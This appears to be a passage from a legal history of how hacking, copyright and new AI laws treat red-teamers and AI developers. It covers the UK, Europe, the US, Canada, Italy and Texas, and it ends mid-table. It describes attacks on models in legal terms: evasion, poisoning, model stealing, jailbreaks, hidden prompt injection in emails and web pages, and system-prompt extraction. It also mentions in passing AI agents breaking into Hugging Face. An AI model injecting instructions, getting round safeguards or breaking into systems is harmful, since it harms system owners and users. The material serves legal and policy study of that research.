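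In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at such a defence. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, included reform of the Act. The accompanying plan, quoted in DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), promises to "better enable" security professionals "to secure computer systems", but that wording doesn't commit ministers to a defence. In CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, a spokesperson called the announcement a turning point, but said the test was whether the legislation delivered a clear and workable defence. Parliament has already written a similar provision, a testing defence for AI image generators.

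The plans for the police are more specific. Police would get Cybercrime Risk Orders, civil orders that restrict what a suspected or convicted hacker may do. Breaching one could lead to prison. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the authorities could use the orders before they had enough evidence to prosecute, and that the National Crime Agency expects them in late 2027 or early 2028. Because the orders would not require a trial, a defence that researchers could raise only at trial would not protect against them. The bill would have to protect good-faith research from both prosecution and these orders.

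### Ten records and a report on the third day

Suppose a researcher finds a shop's customer database online without a password. She copies ten records as proof, then spends two days checking that the data is real and looking for someone to contact. On the third day she reports the leak to the shop and the national authority. She wants no money and publishes nothing.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | Portugal | Germany (2024 draft, never passed) |
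| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form of protection | Guideline and charging policy | Justification in statute | Exemption in statute | Exemption in statute |
| Limits on testing | No unnecessary damage; no further than needed to show the flaw | Necessary and proportionate; no foreseeable damage | Necessary and proportionate; no disruption or changed data; no violation of personal data | Necessary to find the flaw |
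| Whom to tell | Owner first | Owner and CCB | Owner and national cybersecurity centre | Operator, manufacturer or Federal Office |
| Deadline | As soon as possible | Short notice in 24 hours, full notice in 72 | Immediately | None |
| Payment | Owner may offer it; researcher may not demand it | Only if agreed beforehand | Nothing beyond normal professional pay | No rule |
| Publication | By agreement, normally after the fix | With the CCB's consent, or after 90 days without a decision | Data obtained must stay confidential | No rule |
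| Ten records, third day | Probably safe | Probably too late | Doubtful on both counts | Safe if the copying was necessary |

In the Netherlands she would probably be safe on timing. The number of records is a greater risk. One court thought one or two medical files were enough to show the flaw, but another accepted the few records a man had copied by hand. Names and addresses from a shop are also less sensitive than medical files. Prosecutors who weigh the value of her report heavily, as their policy requires, would be unlikely to charge her over eight extra customers' records.

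In Belgium, ten records might well be acceptable, but she has missed the first deadline. Her best argument is that the 24 hours started only when she confirmed the leak. If a court disagrees, she loses the protection entirely, and her own report is the best evidence against her. Portugal requires researchers to report "immediately", so she has no fixed number of hours to rely on there, and she has copied personal data.

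Under present German law the researcher may have committed no access offence, because the database was unsecured. If it had been protected by a password like the one in the Modern Solution case, she could be convicted. In Britain she would probably be guilty if she knew that the shop hadn't authorised her to look, though whether she knew is arguable because the database was open. American federal prosecutors would probably not charge her, since their policy has no reporting deadline.

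### Strict conditions and loose ones

The Belgian result is hard to justify. The researcher did what the law is meant to encourage, and the shop was safer on the third day than on the first. The threat of losing all protection also discourages late reports. If she realises on the second day that she is late, her safest choice is to say nothing, which leaves the database open.

The opposite complaint is that loose conditions protect intruders. The German draft depended largely on a person's intent, so a thief whom the police caught inside a system could claim that he was about to report the flaw, and prosecutors would have to disprove it. A deadline helps because it depends on the date of the report rather than his intentions. But a rule that researchers must report before they learn that anyone has noticed them would also exclude the thief, and it would still protect a researcher who took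 three days to report. Belgium already recommends reporting before the owner resists or an investigation begins, though it doesn't accept this in place of the deadline.

Limits on conduct also make it much easier to tell thieves from researchers. Someone who has copied 80,000 people's details or demanded money has gone beyond what he needed to do under any of these rules, whatever he says about his plans. Strict limits on how much researchers take and what they ask for therefore seem easier to defend than strict limits on time.

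There is little evidence on how these safe harbours work in practice. The Dutch NCSC had received "hundreds" of reports by the time it revised its guideline, about five years after the first version, but there is no count from before 2013 for comparison. Dutch prosecutors wrote in 2020 that they had never prosecuted anyone who stayed within a company's policy. Horst and colleagues traced this claim to a minister's letter that covered only 2013 and 2014. They also cited interviews with young hackers, which suggest that people are more willing to report when an organisation has a clear policy online.

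The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2025) counted 71 participants in a government hacking event, but they had permission to test, so the figure is not evidence about people who needed the safe harbour. Portugal's exemption has been in force only since April 2026. In Britain, the CyberUp Campaign told Parliament that failing to reform the law could cost £4 billion and drive away more than 18,400 skilled professionals. The group is campaigning for that reform, and the Dutch and Belgian figures are too limited to test its forecast.

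## Old hacking laws applied to AI red-teamers, 2020 to 2026

The American charging policy and the European safe harbours protect people who find flaws by getting into systems without permission. Someone testing a chatbot usually hasn't broken in, because she has an account and types into the same box as every other customer. She hasn't guessed a password or opened anyone else's files, and the text that demonstrates the flaw often didn't exist until the model wrote it.

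AI companies control their customers in ways that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the hacking laws. The companies forbid certain requests in their terms of service, which are only a contract. They also train their models to refuse those requests, but a trained refusal may not legally count as a barrier. If a customer keeps making the requests, the company can suspend the account without relying on a statute.

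### Eight attacks on an image service

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to apply the CFAA to research on how attackers can fool, copy or corrupt systems that learn from data. Its hypothetical example is a paid service that labels customers' images. The researcher is an ordinary customer who cannot see the model or its training data. She has accepted terms, based on Google's, that forbid reverse engineering, disrupting the service, building databases from its answers and making derivative works.

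At the time, four federal appeals courts held that a person could exceed authorised access by having an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking a policy or terms of service. Three others required getting past a technical barrier. The table's first three columns of answers cover this access offence, and the last covers the separate offence of intentionally causing damage by sending code or commands. The "After 2021" column applies *Van Buren*, which rejected the improper-purpose view, to the analysis by Kumar and colleagues.

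| Attack | Narrow courts, 2020 | Broad courts, 2020 | After 2021 | Damage offence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion: altering an input so that the model mislabels it | No | No | No | No |
| Model inversion: working out private features of the training data | No | Possible | Probably not | No |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | Probably not | No |
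| Model stealing: copying a model by studying its answers | No | Possible | Probably not | No |
| Reprogramming: making the model do a different task | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Poisoning: corrupting the data that the model learns from | No | Possible | Probably not | Yes |
| Supply chain: tampering with a model before others download it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software flaws: exploiting bugs in the programs around the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

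Evasion carried the least legal risk. Researchers had added noise to X-ray images so that a system classed abnormal ones as normal, and the hypothetical terms of service don't forbid sending misleading images. Model stealing was riskier because researchers had copied commercial models for less than $3, and a court might call that reverse engineering, which the terms do forbid. In that case, the same experiment could have been lawful in New York and a federal crime in Massachusetts.

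Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and a year later it did. The ruling removed most of the legal risk under the access offence for someone who only sends queries, but it did not change the damage offence. The Court also left open whether breaking a contract's limits on access could ever make that access unauthorized.

The paper's conclusion about reprogramming seems too severe. In its example, researchers made an image classifier count squares. This didn't mislabel anyone else's images, and the offence requires an intent to cause damage, not just an intent to send the query. Poisoning is easier to call damage. Internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks, which it then repeated to other users, and Microsoft had to withdraw it within a day of its release.

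### Prompt injection and the "areas" of a model

Three of the four authors returned to the subject once chatbots were in wide use. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Kumar, 2024) considers prompt injection, or giving a language model an input that makes it behave against its designer's wishes. Jailbreaking a chatbot is one form of it. In a typical application, a filter checks the user's text, the application adds hidden instructions (the system prompt), the model writes an answer, and another filter checks the answer. A successful injection defeats at least one of these.

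Someone with no right to use an application who bypasses its login to attack it clearly commits the access offence. An ordinary customer's case is harder, because after *Van Buren* her liability depends on whether she has reached an area of the computer that is closed to her. If her prompts cause a chatbot to reveal confidential training data, it is unclear whether she has reached such an area or has only used the text box that was open to her.

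Albert and colleagues find support for both answers in the Court's opinion. In some passages, the Court treats the offence as a kind of entry. On that view, the customer is like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks somebody inside into telling him a secret, which is dishonest but isn't breaking in. In other passages, the Court requires only that she obtain information that is "off limits", and a filter or hidden instruction might be enough to make it so. They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

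They also suggest that liability would grow if courts saw a language model as one database with no separate areas. The Court's test seems to imply the opposite, because a customer who may enter the only area has no off-limits area to enter.

For a customer with a valid account, their answers differ according to how the injection arrives and what it does:

- **Typed in directly, to get information.** The access offence is possible. The damage offence is unlikely, because courts have generally held that disclosing information does not damage a computer.
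- **Planted elsewhere, to get information.** The attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and somebody else's AI tool reads them. The access offence is less likely, because it is the innocent user who gains access, and does so unintentionally.
- **Typed in directly, to harm the system.** The damage offence is likely if the attack interrupts the service or corrupts other people's answers. Even a temporary interruption may be enough, since one appeals court accepted that a union's mass emails had damaged a company's systems by slowing them down.
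- **Planted elsewhere, to harm the system.** The damage offence is possible, but a prosecutor would have to show that the attacker intended harm that reached the model through someone else.

Language models also do things that nobody expected, so it may be hard to prove that a particular prompt caused a lasting change.

*Ignore Prior Instructions*, in the Cornell Policy Review, points out that under a strict reading of *Van Buren*, a planted prompt injection can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access. The law could then get these cases backwards, failing to cover a thief who hides instructions in an email while still exposing to liability a researcher who openly types a question into her own account.

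#### Is a refusal a barrier?

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, takes a stricter view. He argues that code separates what a model may produce from what it may not, so a person who deliberately gets round that code has no authorisation. He mainly compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website to see or change restricted records. Kerr regards SQL injection as illegal access, and Kilovaty would treat prompt injection the same way. He thinks newly generated text counts as information obtained, and that a string of odd characters added to a request can show that the user meant to defeat the safeguard.

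Kilovaty would punish only some prompt injections, especially those that produce output such as malicious code. He concedes that it is hard to tell whether an AI safeguard is a "real barrier" or only a "speed bump", a distinction he takes from Kerr. The law might have to consider the user's state of mind and the nature of the content instead.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompting as hacking, because the user only asks a question and the model answers it. The paper takes the same view of someone who downloads a model and retrains it to remove its safeguards, since the provider has already handed over the whole model. If that person uses the model's output to break into a website, the break-in may violate the CFAA, but using the model does not.

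The comparison with SQL injection works only for some applications. A tester who gets a bank's chatbot to show other customers' balances has exposed private information, roughly as an SQL attacker does, but a tester who gets a chatbot to write a fraudulent email has taken nobody's records. If she sends the email to a victim, prosecutors can charge her with fraud without using the hacking law.

Courts have given very little guidance. The nearest case Albert and colleagues found was the Boston transit authority's suit against three MIT students, in which the second judge doubted that a conference talk was a "transmission". Albert and colleagues think a defendant could also argue that punishing someone for typing an English sentence violates the First Amendment, but a court might answer that a prompt works like computer code, which gets weaker protection.

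### Banned accounts

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and 21 other researchers and lawyers proposed a way for companies to remove some of this risk without waiting for courts or Congress. They compared the leading AI companies' policies and found that the companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Usage policies generally ban prompts that draw out harmful answers, so a researcher testing whether a model will write hate speech has to break them. The company can then close the researcher's account or sue.

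One of the 23, Reid Southen, had already lost several accounts while investigating whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced other people's work. Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against users who tried to violate intellectual property rights. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, along with the subscription fees.

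Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such research. Southen would have needed both, because the legal promise alone would not have let him keep using Midjourney, and the technical one alone would not have stopped the company from suing him over what he published.

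A company can't promise not to suspend researchers' accounts unless it knows which accounts are theirs. The paper suggests letting trusted universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers, or creating a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts. Vouching would be quicker for those who qualify, but it would add to the advantage academics already have over independent researchers in getting companies' permission. Researchers wouldn't need a university post to appeal, though the suspension would interrupt their work.

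The evidence that account bans deter research is weaker than the evidence about the older hacking laws. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They describe researchers who test milder attacks than they otherwise would, or who show their findings only to close contacts. They also report that independent work concentrates on models that researchers can download, such as Meta's, because using them doesn't require an account that a company could close. This avoids bans but diverts attention from the closed systems that millions of people use. More than 350 others signed an open letter supporting legal protection for AI research. The signatures are evidence that the idea was popular, but they don't measure how much work the bans had prevented.

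Opening a new account after a ban may worsen a researcher's legal position. Breaking a rule does not by itself end her permission to use the service, but after a ban the company can argue that she has none. The Department of Justice accepts that a clear cease-and-desist letter ends authorisation. If a ban does the same, she could face the offences that apply only to people with no authorisation, including the one that punishes accidental damage.

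The department's charging policy might not cover her even if her motives were good, because it protects testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Getting a chatbot to reveal private records clearly fits that description, but showing that it gives worse financial advice to women may not. Longpre and colleagues therefore extended the definition to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) observed that Congress encouraged protection for security research but that AI safety research did not yet have it.

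### The copyright exemption for AI research

Researchers also sought an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA, the law against breaking digital locks. Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for one that would let people study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, and two advocacy groups wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness.

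Software and entertainment groups opposed the request. The organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared it would cover any disc player containing AI. They and a group representing creators also argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office has no power to change.

The Register of Copyrights largely agreed with that last point. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright, but found that section 1201 was not what prevented it. She considered three obstacles:

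- **Accounts.** A researcher who signs up again after a ban still uses a valid login. Most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even if she had no permission.
- **Rate limits.** These cap how many queries a customer can send in a given time. A researcher who slows down to stay under the cap is obeying it.
- **Safeguards.** A digital lock normally requires something like a password before it opens. AI safeguards require nothing of the kind, and a "near infinite variety of prompts" will get past them. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

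The Register also wanted an example of research that somebody had abandoned because of section 1201, and nobody supplied one. A team of academics had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreaking study partly because repeated attempts led to suspension, but it did not blame the law. The team had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. The Register added that an exemption might do harm by implying that testing outside its terms was illegal when it probably wasn't.

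The NTIA disagreed on one point, as it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt, which the company had trained the model to keep secret, did count as breaking a lock. It also gave more weight to researchers' general statements that the law deterred them. The Register's view seems closer to the statute's wording. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office's Suzy Wilson said the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

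The Copyright Office's refusal still gave researchers some help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that a researcher whom a company threatens under section 1201 can now cite the Office's reasoning in reply. She could try the same argument under the CFAA, since a safeguard that doesn't control access under section 1201 may not count as a barrier to access under the CFAA either. But a court wouldn't have to accept the comparison, and the Office's reasoning gives her no defence to a claim for breach of contract.

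The Office has since begun its next round of reviews. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review. The general exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026. Its announcement does not list the subjects of all ten, so it is unclear whether AI research is among them. Anyone who requests an exemption for AI research again will need to provide the evidence that was missing in 2024.

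### When a company calls prompting a hack

In February 2024 OpenAI asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a copyright suit by The New York Times. As Albert and colleagues recount, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT by using "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use.

OpenAI made this allegation in its defence, not as a claim under the CFAA, and the Times was collecting evidence for a lawsuit. The U.S. Copyright Office called the allegation vague and saw no clear link to section 1201. The allegation is weak evidence that OpenAI would sue a safety researcher. But it shows how easily a company can describe unwelcome prompting as an attack, and a researcher who receives a lawyer's letter making that accusation may not want to test it in court. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that early researchers of generative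 AI had begun to receive threats like those security researchers had faced.

OpenAI's security page also welcomes hackers who act in good faith, and the company runs a bug bounty for "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". A researcher who finds a way into other customers' conversations would know that it qualifies. If she finds that the model encourages self-harm when a user writes in an unusual language, she would have to read the detailed rules to learn whether that does too.

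HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard terms that organisations can use to authorise AI testing and promise legal protection. CyberScoop reported that it was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security. It also extends the company's 2022 standard for ordinary software, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

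Common wording means that companies don't have to write their own terms and researchers don't have to interpret each company's version. But it protects researchers only from organisations that adopt it, and disputes may be hard to settle. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guidance for its general standard, excludes research done for extortion and refers disputes about good faith to common best practices in security research. Security researchers have had decades to develop such practices, but Longpre and colleagues found that people in AI testing disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and even about whether to release the prompts at all.

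### Impostors and early publication

AI companies have good reasons to be cautious about these promises. A fraudster who wants a chatbot to write malware can claim to be testing it, and his prompts may look the same as a researcher's. If a company must leave his account open while it investigates, he can keep collecting answers. The U.S. Copyright Office raised similar worries about abuse when it discussed letting researchers bypass controls without permission. It also mentioned cost, because companies pay for the computing power each query uses, and heavy testing could make free services harder to offer.

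Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing many ordinary software flaws, because anyone can copy a jailbreak, while exploiting a software flaw may take skill. Delaying publication until there is a fix also helps less. A software company can often close a particular hole, but a safeguard that a model has learned from examples is never complete, and blocking one wording may leave many others that work. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so privately warning one company does not protect the others' users.

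Supporters of safe harbours reply that the current rules mostly stop the wrong people. Kumar and colleagues called broad terms of service "security theater", because criminals ignore the terms that careful researchers read. Criminals may not need researchers' help anyway. In an early test cited by the U.S. Copyright Office, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content even when nobody tried to evade them. Many researchers already limit the harm from publishing their findings by including only a few examples and shortening or removing dangerous answers.

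The worry about publication seems easier to address than the worry about impostors. A company can promise not to sue researchers who report a flaw to it first, wait a fixed time before publishing and leave out working prompts for the most dangerous material. Someone who sells a jailbreak to fraudsters then loses that protection, even if he calls himself a researcher. Account suspensions are different because the company often has to decide while suspicious prompts are still arriving, before anyone has written a report. Companies could reasonably keep automatic suspensions if they also gave researchers a quick appeal and restored the accounts of those who could show what they were testing.

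A company can waive only its own legal claims against a researcher. It can't authorise a test that is itself a crime, such as getting a model to produce child abuse images.

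## The first criminal duties aimed at AI developers, 2022 to mid-2026

Since 2022, legislators have drafted offences about AI systems themselves, such as releasing a dangerous system or leaving out its safeguards. Italy and Britain have enacted theirs, but Canada's bill never became law. An American bill reached the Senate calendar in May 2026, and Texas chose civil penalties instead. Legislators had settled most of the wording of these measures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

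### Canada's offence of releasing a dangerous system

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. AIDA relied mostly on administrative penalties, but the Library of Parliament notes that sections 38 to 40 also created offences punishable by a fine or imprisonment. Section 38 covered building AI with personal information that the developer knew or believed had been obtained through a crime.

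Section 39 was the first attempt at a general crime of dangerous release. According to Shibley Righton's *Canada Proposes Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, it applied to a person who made an AI system available "without lawful excuse", knowing that its use was likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about whether it was. The offence also required that the harm occur, either as physical or psychological injury to an individual or as substantial damage to an individual's property. A second offence covered people who released a system intending to defraud the public. First Reference, a Canadian compliance publisher, gives the maximum penalties for these offences as $25 million or 5% of global revenue, or imprisonment.

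The bill's main offence covered making a dangerous system available but not using one, although the law firm Blakes described it as covering both. Running a test is a use, so an engineer who tried out an unrestricted model on his employer's own machines would not have committed the offence, however carelessly he did it.

Another reason the offence would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in is the bill's definition of harm. Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) defined harm as something that happens to an individual or an individual's property, which excludes damage to a company's server.

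The bill would have put some researchers at risk. Suppose an academic downloads a free model, removes its safeguards to study how easy this is, and posts the result for colleagues to check. She has made a system available knowing what it will do. If a stranger then used it to hurt somebody, she would have had to argue that the harm had not been likely or that research was a lawful excuse. The bill did not define "lawful excuse", and it had no exception for testing. No court considered the question, because the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, as KYE Protocol's *AIDA — Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Bill C-27, federal)* records.

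### The GUARD Act, before and after committee

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, S. 3062, in October 2025. Most of it concerns age checks and a ban on minors using AI companions, both enforced through civil penalties. Section 4 would add two crimes to the federal criminal code, one concerning sexual content and the other concerning suicide, self-harm and violence.

The US Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), as reported on 11 May 2026, replaces the bill's original text. The original made it a crime to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot, knowing or recklessly disregarding that it "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexual conduct. The replacement applies only to people who make a chatbot "publicly available". It also drops the reference to risk, so the chatbot must actually engage minors in sexual material or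 make such material available to them. The violence offence originally had no age limit and included chatbots that merely encouraged or promoted suicide, but it now covers only those that solicit, induce or coerce minors. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence, and neither version provides for prison.

The change in the first few words matters greatly to a company's own testers. Before launch, a team might run a thousand simulated conversations with testers posing as 13-year-olds and find that three turn sexual. Under the original text, the team would then be developing a chatbot that it knew posed a risk to minors, and continuing would arguably be a crime even if the remaining work was to remove the risk. Under the new text, there is no offence until the company releases the chatbot to the public, by which time the team may have fixed it.

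Neither version of the bill mentions testing, and nothing in it suggests that senators made the change to protect testers. The protection is also insecure, because the US House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), in a draft dated 28 April 2026, kept the words "design, develop, or make available" and the reference to risk. If both chambers passed their own versions, the position of in-house testers would depend on which wording became law.

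The bill also doesn't define "reckless disregard." It is unclear how even the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness would apply to a chatbot that misbehaves in one conversation in a million. No test can show that the rate is zero, so a company that tests thoroughly will usually know of some remaining failures when it launches. The Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* calls the criminal standard vague. It also objects to a disclosure every 30 minutes, which the replacement text dropped, but its complaint about vagueness applies to both versions.

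The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill then went onto the Senate's calendar, so the full Senate can consider it but doesn't have to.

### Italy's duty to build in safeguards

Italy went furthest, because its offence can apply before release and doesn't require that anyone be hurt. Parliament authorised it in Law 132 of 23 September 2025, in force from 10 October that year (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Article 24 delegated the drafting to the government and required it to create offences of intentionally or negligently failing to adopt or update safety measures for producing, distributing and professionally using AI systems. The failure had to create a concrete danger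 to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the State.

The Italian government approved a draft in June 2026 and a final text on 4 August. The text became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The decree adds article 437-bis to the criminal code, directly after an old offence of removing or failing to install safety equipment at work.

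The first paragraph applies to people who design, train, produce, market or professionally use a high-risk AI system. They commit the offence if they omit technical measures suited to preventing malfunctions, or the necessary human oversight, and the omission creates a concrete danger. The prison term is one to five years, or two to eight for the gravest dangers. The government's explanatory report, printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), describes the aim as punishing the human omission, not the system. For example, if a company sold software that controls a city's water supply with no way for staff to override it, and the software nearly released untreated water, the managers responsible could be guilty even though nobody drank any.

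#### Gross negligence

Negligence is a crime only if it is gross, and the sentence is then reduced by between a sixth and a third. The maximum falls from five years to four years and two months, or from eight years to six years and eight months, which is still severe for carelessness. The drafters borrowed the threshold from a 2017 law on doctors' mistakes. They reasoned that AI changes quickly and has competing sets of technical standards, so departing from one of them should not by itself be a crime.

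In *Intelligenza artificiale*, written before the decree was published, Rinaldini (2026) approves of the limits but worries about how courts will apply them. Even a diligent developer may fail to foresee what a complex system will do. If judges infer gross negligence from the fact that something went badly wrong, she argues, the offence will become strict liability in practice and the most cautious firms will leave the market. Her concern seems justified, because courts have much less established practice to draw on when judging AI testing than when judging medical negligence.

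The restriction to high-risk systems protects developers more firmly. The decree takes its definition of high-risk from the European Union's AI Act, which lists uses such as critical infrastructure, recruitment, education and policing. A general chatbot or coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful. An Italian engineer whose unrestricted model escaped from a test and damaged another firm's server would probably not commit this offence. The model might not count as high-risk, and a damaged server seldom endangers anyone's life.

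#### Where testing fits

Neither the explanatory report's account of the article nor Rinaldini's analysis mentions an exception for testers. The same decree regulates the research and testing of AI for the police in some detail, so its drafters had thought about testing in that setting.

The gap may not matter much for a company's own staff. The AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems, so a court would be more likely to treat a missing test as the careless omission than to punish someone for running a test. The harder case is a dangerous test before the product goes on sale. The AI Act mostly excludes research and testing at that stage, except for testing in real-world conditions, but article 437-bis expressly covers design and training. A defendant could argue that she can't have omitted measures that the AI Act did not yet require of her. Her argument is stronger because the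 EU was preparing to postpone some of the AI Act's duties, according to the papers accompanying the draft.

The second paragraph poses a greater risk to outside researchers. Anyone who alters how a high-risk system works without having lawful control of it, and thereby creates a concrete danger, faces two to six years in prison, or three to ten in the most serious cases. The explanatory report calls this a closing provision, meant to ensure that saboteurs can be punished as well as careless developers. The provision requires intent, but its text treats the danger as a required result of the act, so one could argue that only the alteration has to be intentional.

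Suppose a researcher finds that a hospital's system for ranking emergency patients accepts hidden instructions in referral letters. She sends one to prove it, and the system moves a seriously ill man down the queue for ten minutes. She altered the system on purpose and put him in danger, and the article gives her good faith no special weight. Her research was reckless, and few people would want to protect it fully, but she faces a heavier sentence than a developer who deliberately left the vulnerability unfixed.

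#### The company's liability

Italian companies can also be liable under a 2001 law that lists the offences that apply to organisations. The decree adds article 437-bis to that list, with a fine of 600 to 1,000 "quotas", units whose value a court adjusts to the company's means. A court can also suspend the company's licences or bar it from public contracts, but it can't shut the business down, because the drafters thought that would be disproportionate.

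Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that a company is liable only if someone in it committed the offence in its interest or to its advantage. Saving money on safety checks or launching earlier would meet this condition. Rinaldini adds that the company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual, which helps prosecutors when many teams have worked on one system. Unlike in American federal law, a company can defend itself by showing it had an effective compliance programme.

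### Britain's image generators

Legislators had to settle in law whether testers could check AI models for the ability to generate child abuse images, because a test that gets past a model's safeguards produces illegal material. Under a 1978 statute in England and Wales, it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. The defence of having a legitimate reason covers possessing or showing such images, but not making them. A tester who asked an image model for one to check its safeguards would therefore commit a serious offence if the safeguards failed.

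The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, added an offence of possessing, making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum of five years in prison. The words "made or adapted" exclude an ordinary image model that a criminal misuses, much as the Convention on Cybercrime tried to exclude ordinary security software. A company that releases a general model with weak safeguards therefore doesn't commit this offence. But a researcher who retrained such a model to produce these images, in order to find out how easily criminals could do so, would have adapted it for the forbidden use.

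In November 2025, nine months after introducing the bill, the government proposed an amendment to let ministers authorise organisations, such as AI companies and child protection organisations, to test AI models under conditions that the government sets. Ministers accepted that the existing law kept developers from checking their models properly, so the authorities could act only after somebody had made and shared the images. The amendment also covered tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. Parliament passed the offence and the testing provision in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

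The protection works like a licence, covering testers only once ministers have put the scheme into operation and authorised their organisation. The Act's passage therefore didn't by itself protect anyone. An independent researcher who suspects that a company's model makes abuse images can't test it and explain herself afterwards. This rule is easier to defend here than in most security research, where it would be a bad one because it favours established institutions and lets the government control who may look for flaws. Abuse images are harmful even when made with good intentions, especially if they show a real child's face, and an offender could easily claim to be testing.

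### Testing for the same images in the United States

American testers cannot apply for such a licence under 18 U.S.C. § 2252A, the main federal statute on possessing and distributing child abuse images. The definition of those images includes computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. Section 1466A also covers obscene drawings and cartoons. The possession offence has an affirmative defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This defence suits a person who comes across an image by accident, but it is nearly useless to a testing team, which may send a model thousands of prompts and keep the results as evidence.

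The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research doesn't protect red-teamers either, because it covers only charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An AI company's promise not to sue also doesn't protect them, because it can't authorise a crime.

A cautious company can test separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic pictures of clothed children, and treat a model that does both as dangerous. But these tests don't show whether the safeguard against combining the two works, so the company has to guess about the most important failure, which an offender who has downloaded the model can test for directly.

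### Texas's red-teaming defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, is a civil statute that only the state's attorney general can enforce. It forbids developing or deploying AI with certain aims, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes, or producing child abuse images. If a violation can be corrected, the company has 60 days to do so before it faces a penalty. Penalties for violations that can't be corrected can reach $200,000 each.

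A defendant may not be found liable if it discovers the violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing", or through feedback from another person. An internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The attorney general can't seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

The provision gives companies a reason to look for problems and to listen to outsiders who report them, whereas most of the laws in this history gave companies a reason to threaten those outsiders with legal action. But it protects only the company, which could still sue a researcher for breaking its terms of service even if the researcher's report had saved it from a $200,000 penalty.

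The defence also fits poorly with the rest of the Act. Most of the prohibitions require intent, and a company that intended its chatbot to encourage suicide would know this without red-teaming. The defence might help where one employee had a bad purpose that managers didn't know about, or where a company wants to end an investigation early. It would be far more useful in a negligence law, because companies can break such a law by accident and discover it later.

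### The texts compared

| Law | Conduct | Fault level | Harm required | Who is liable | Testing |
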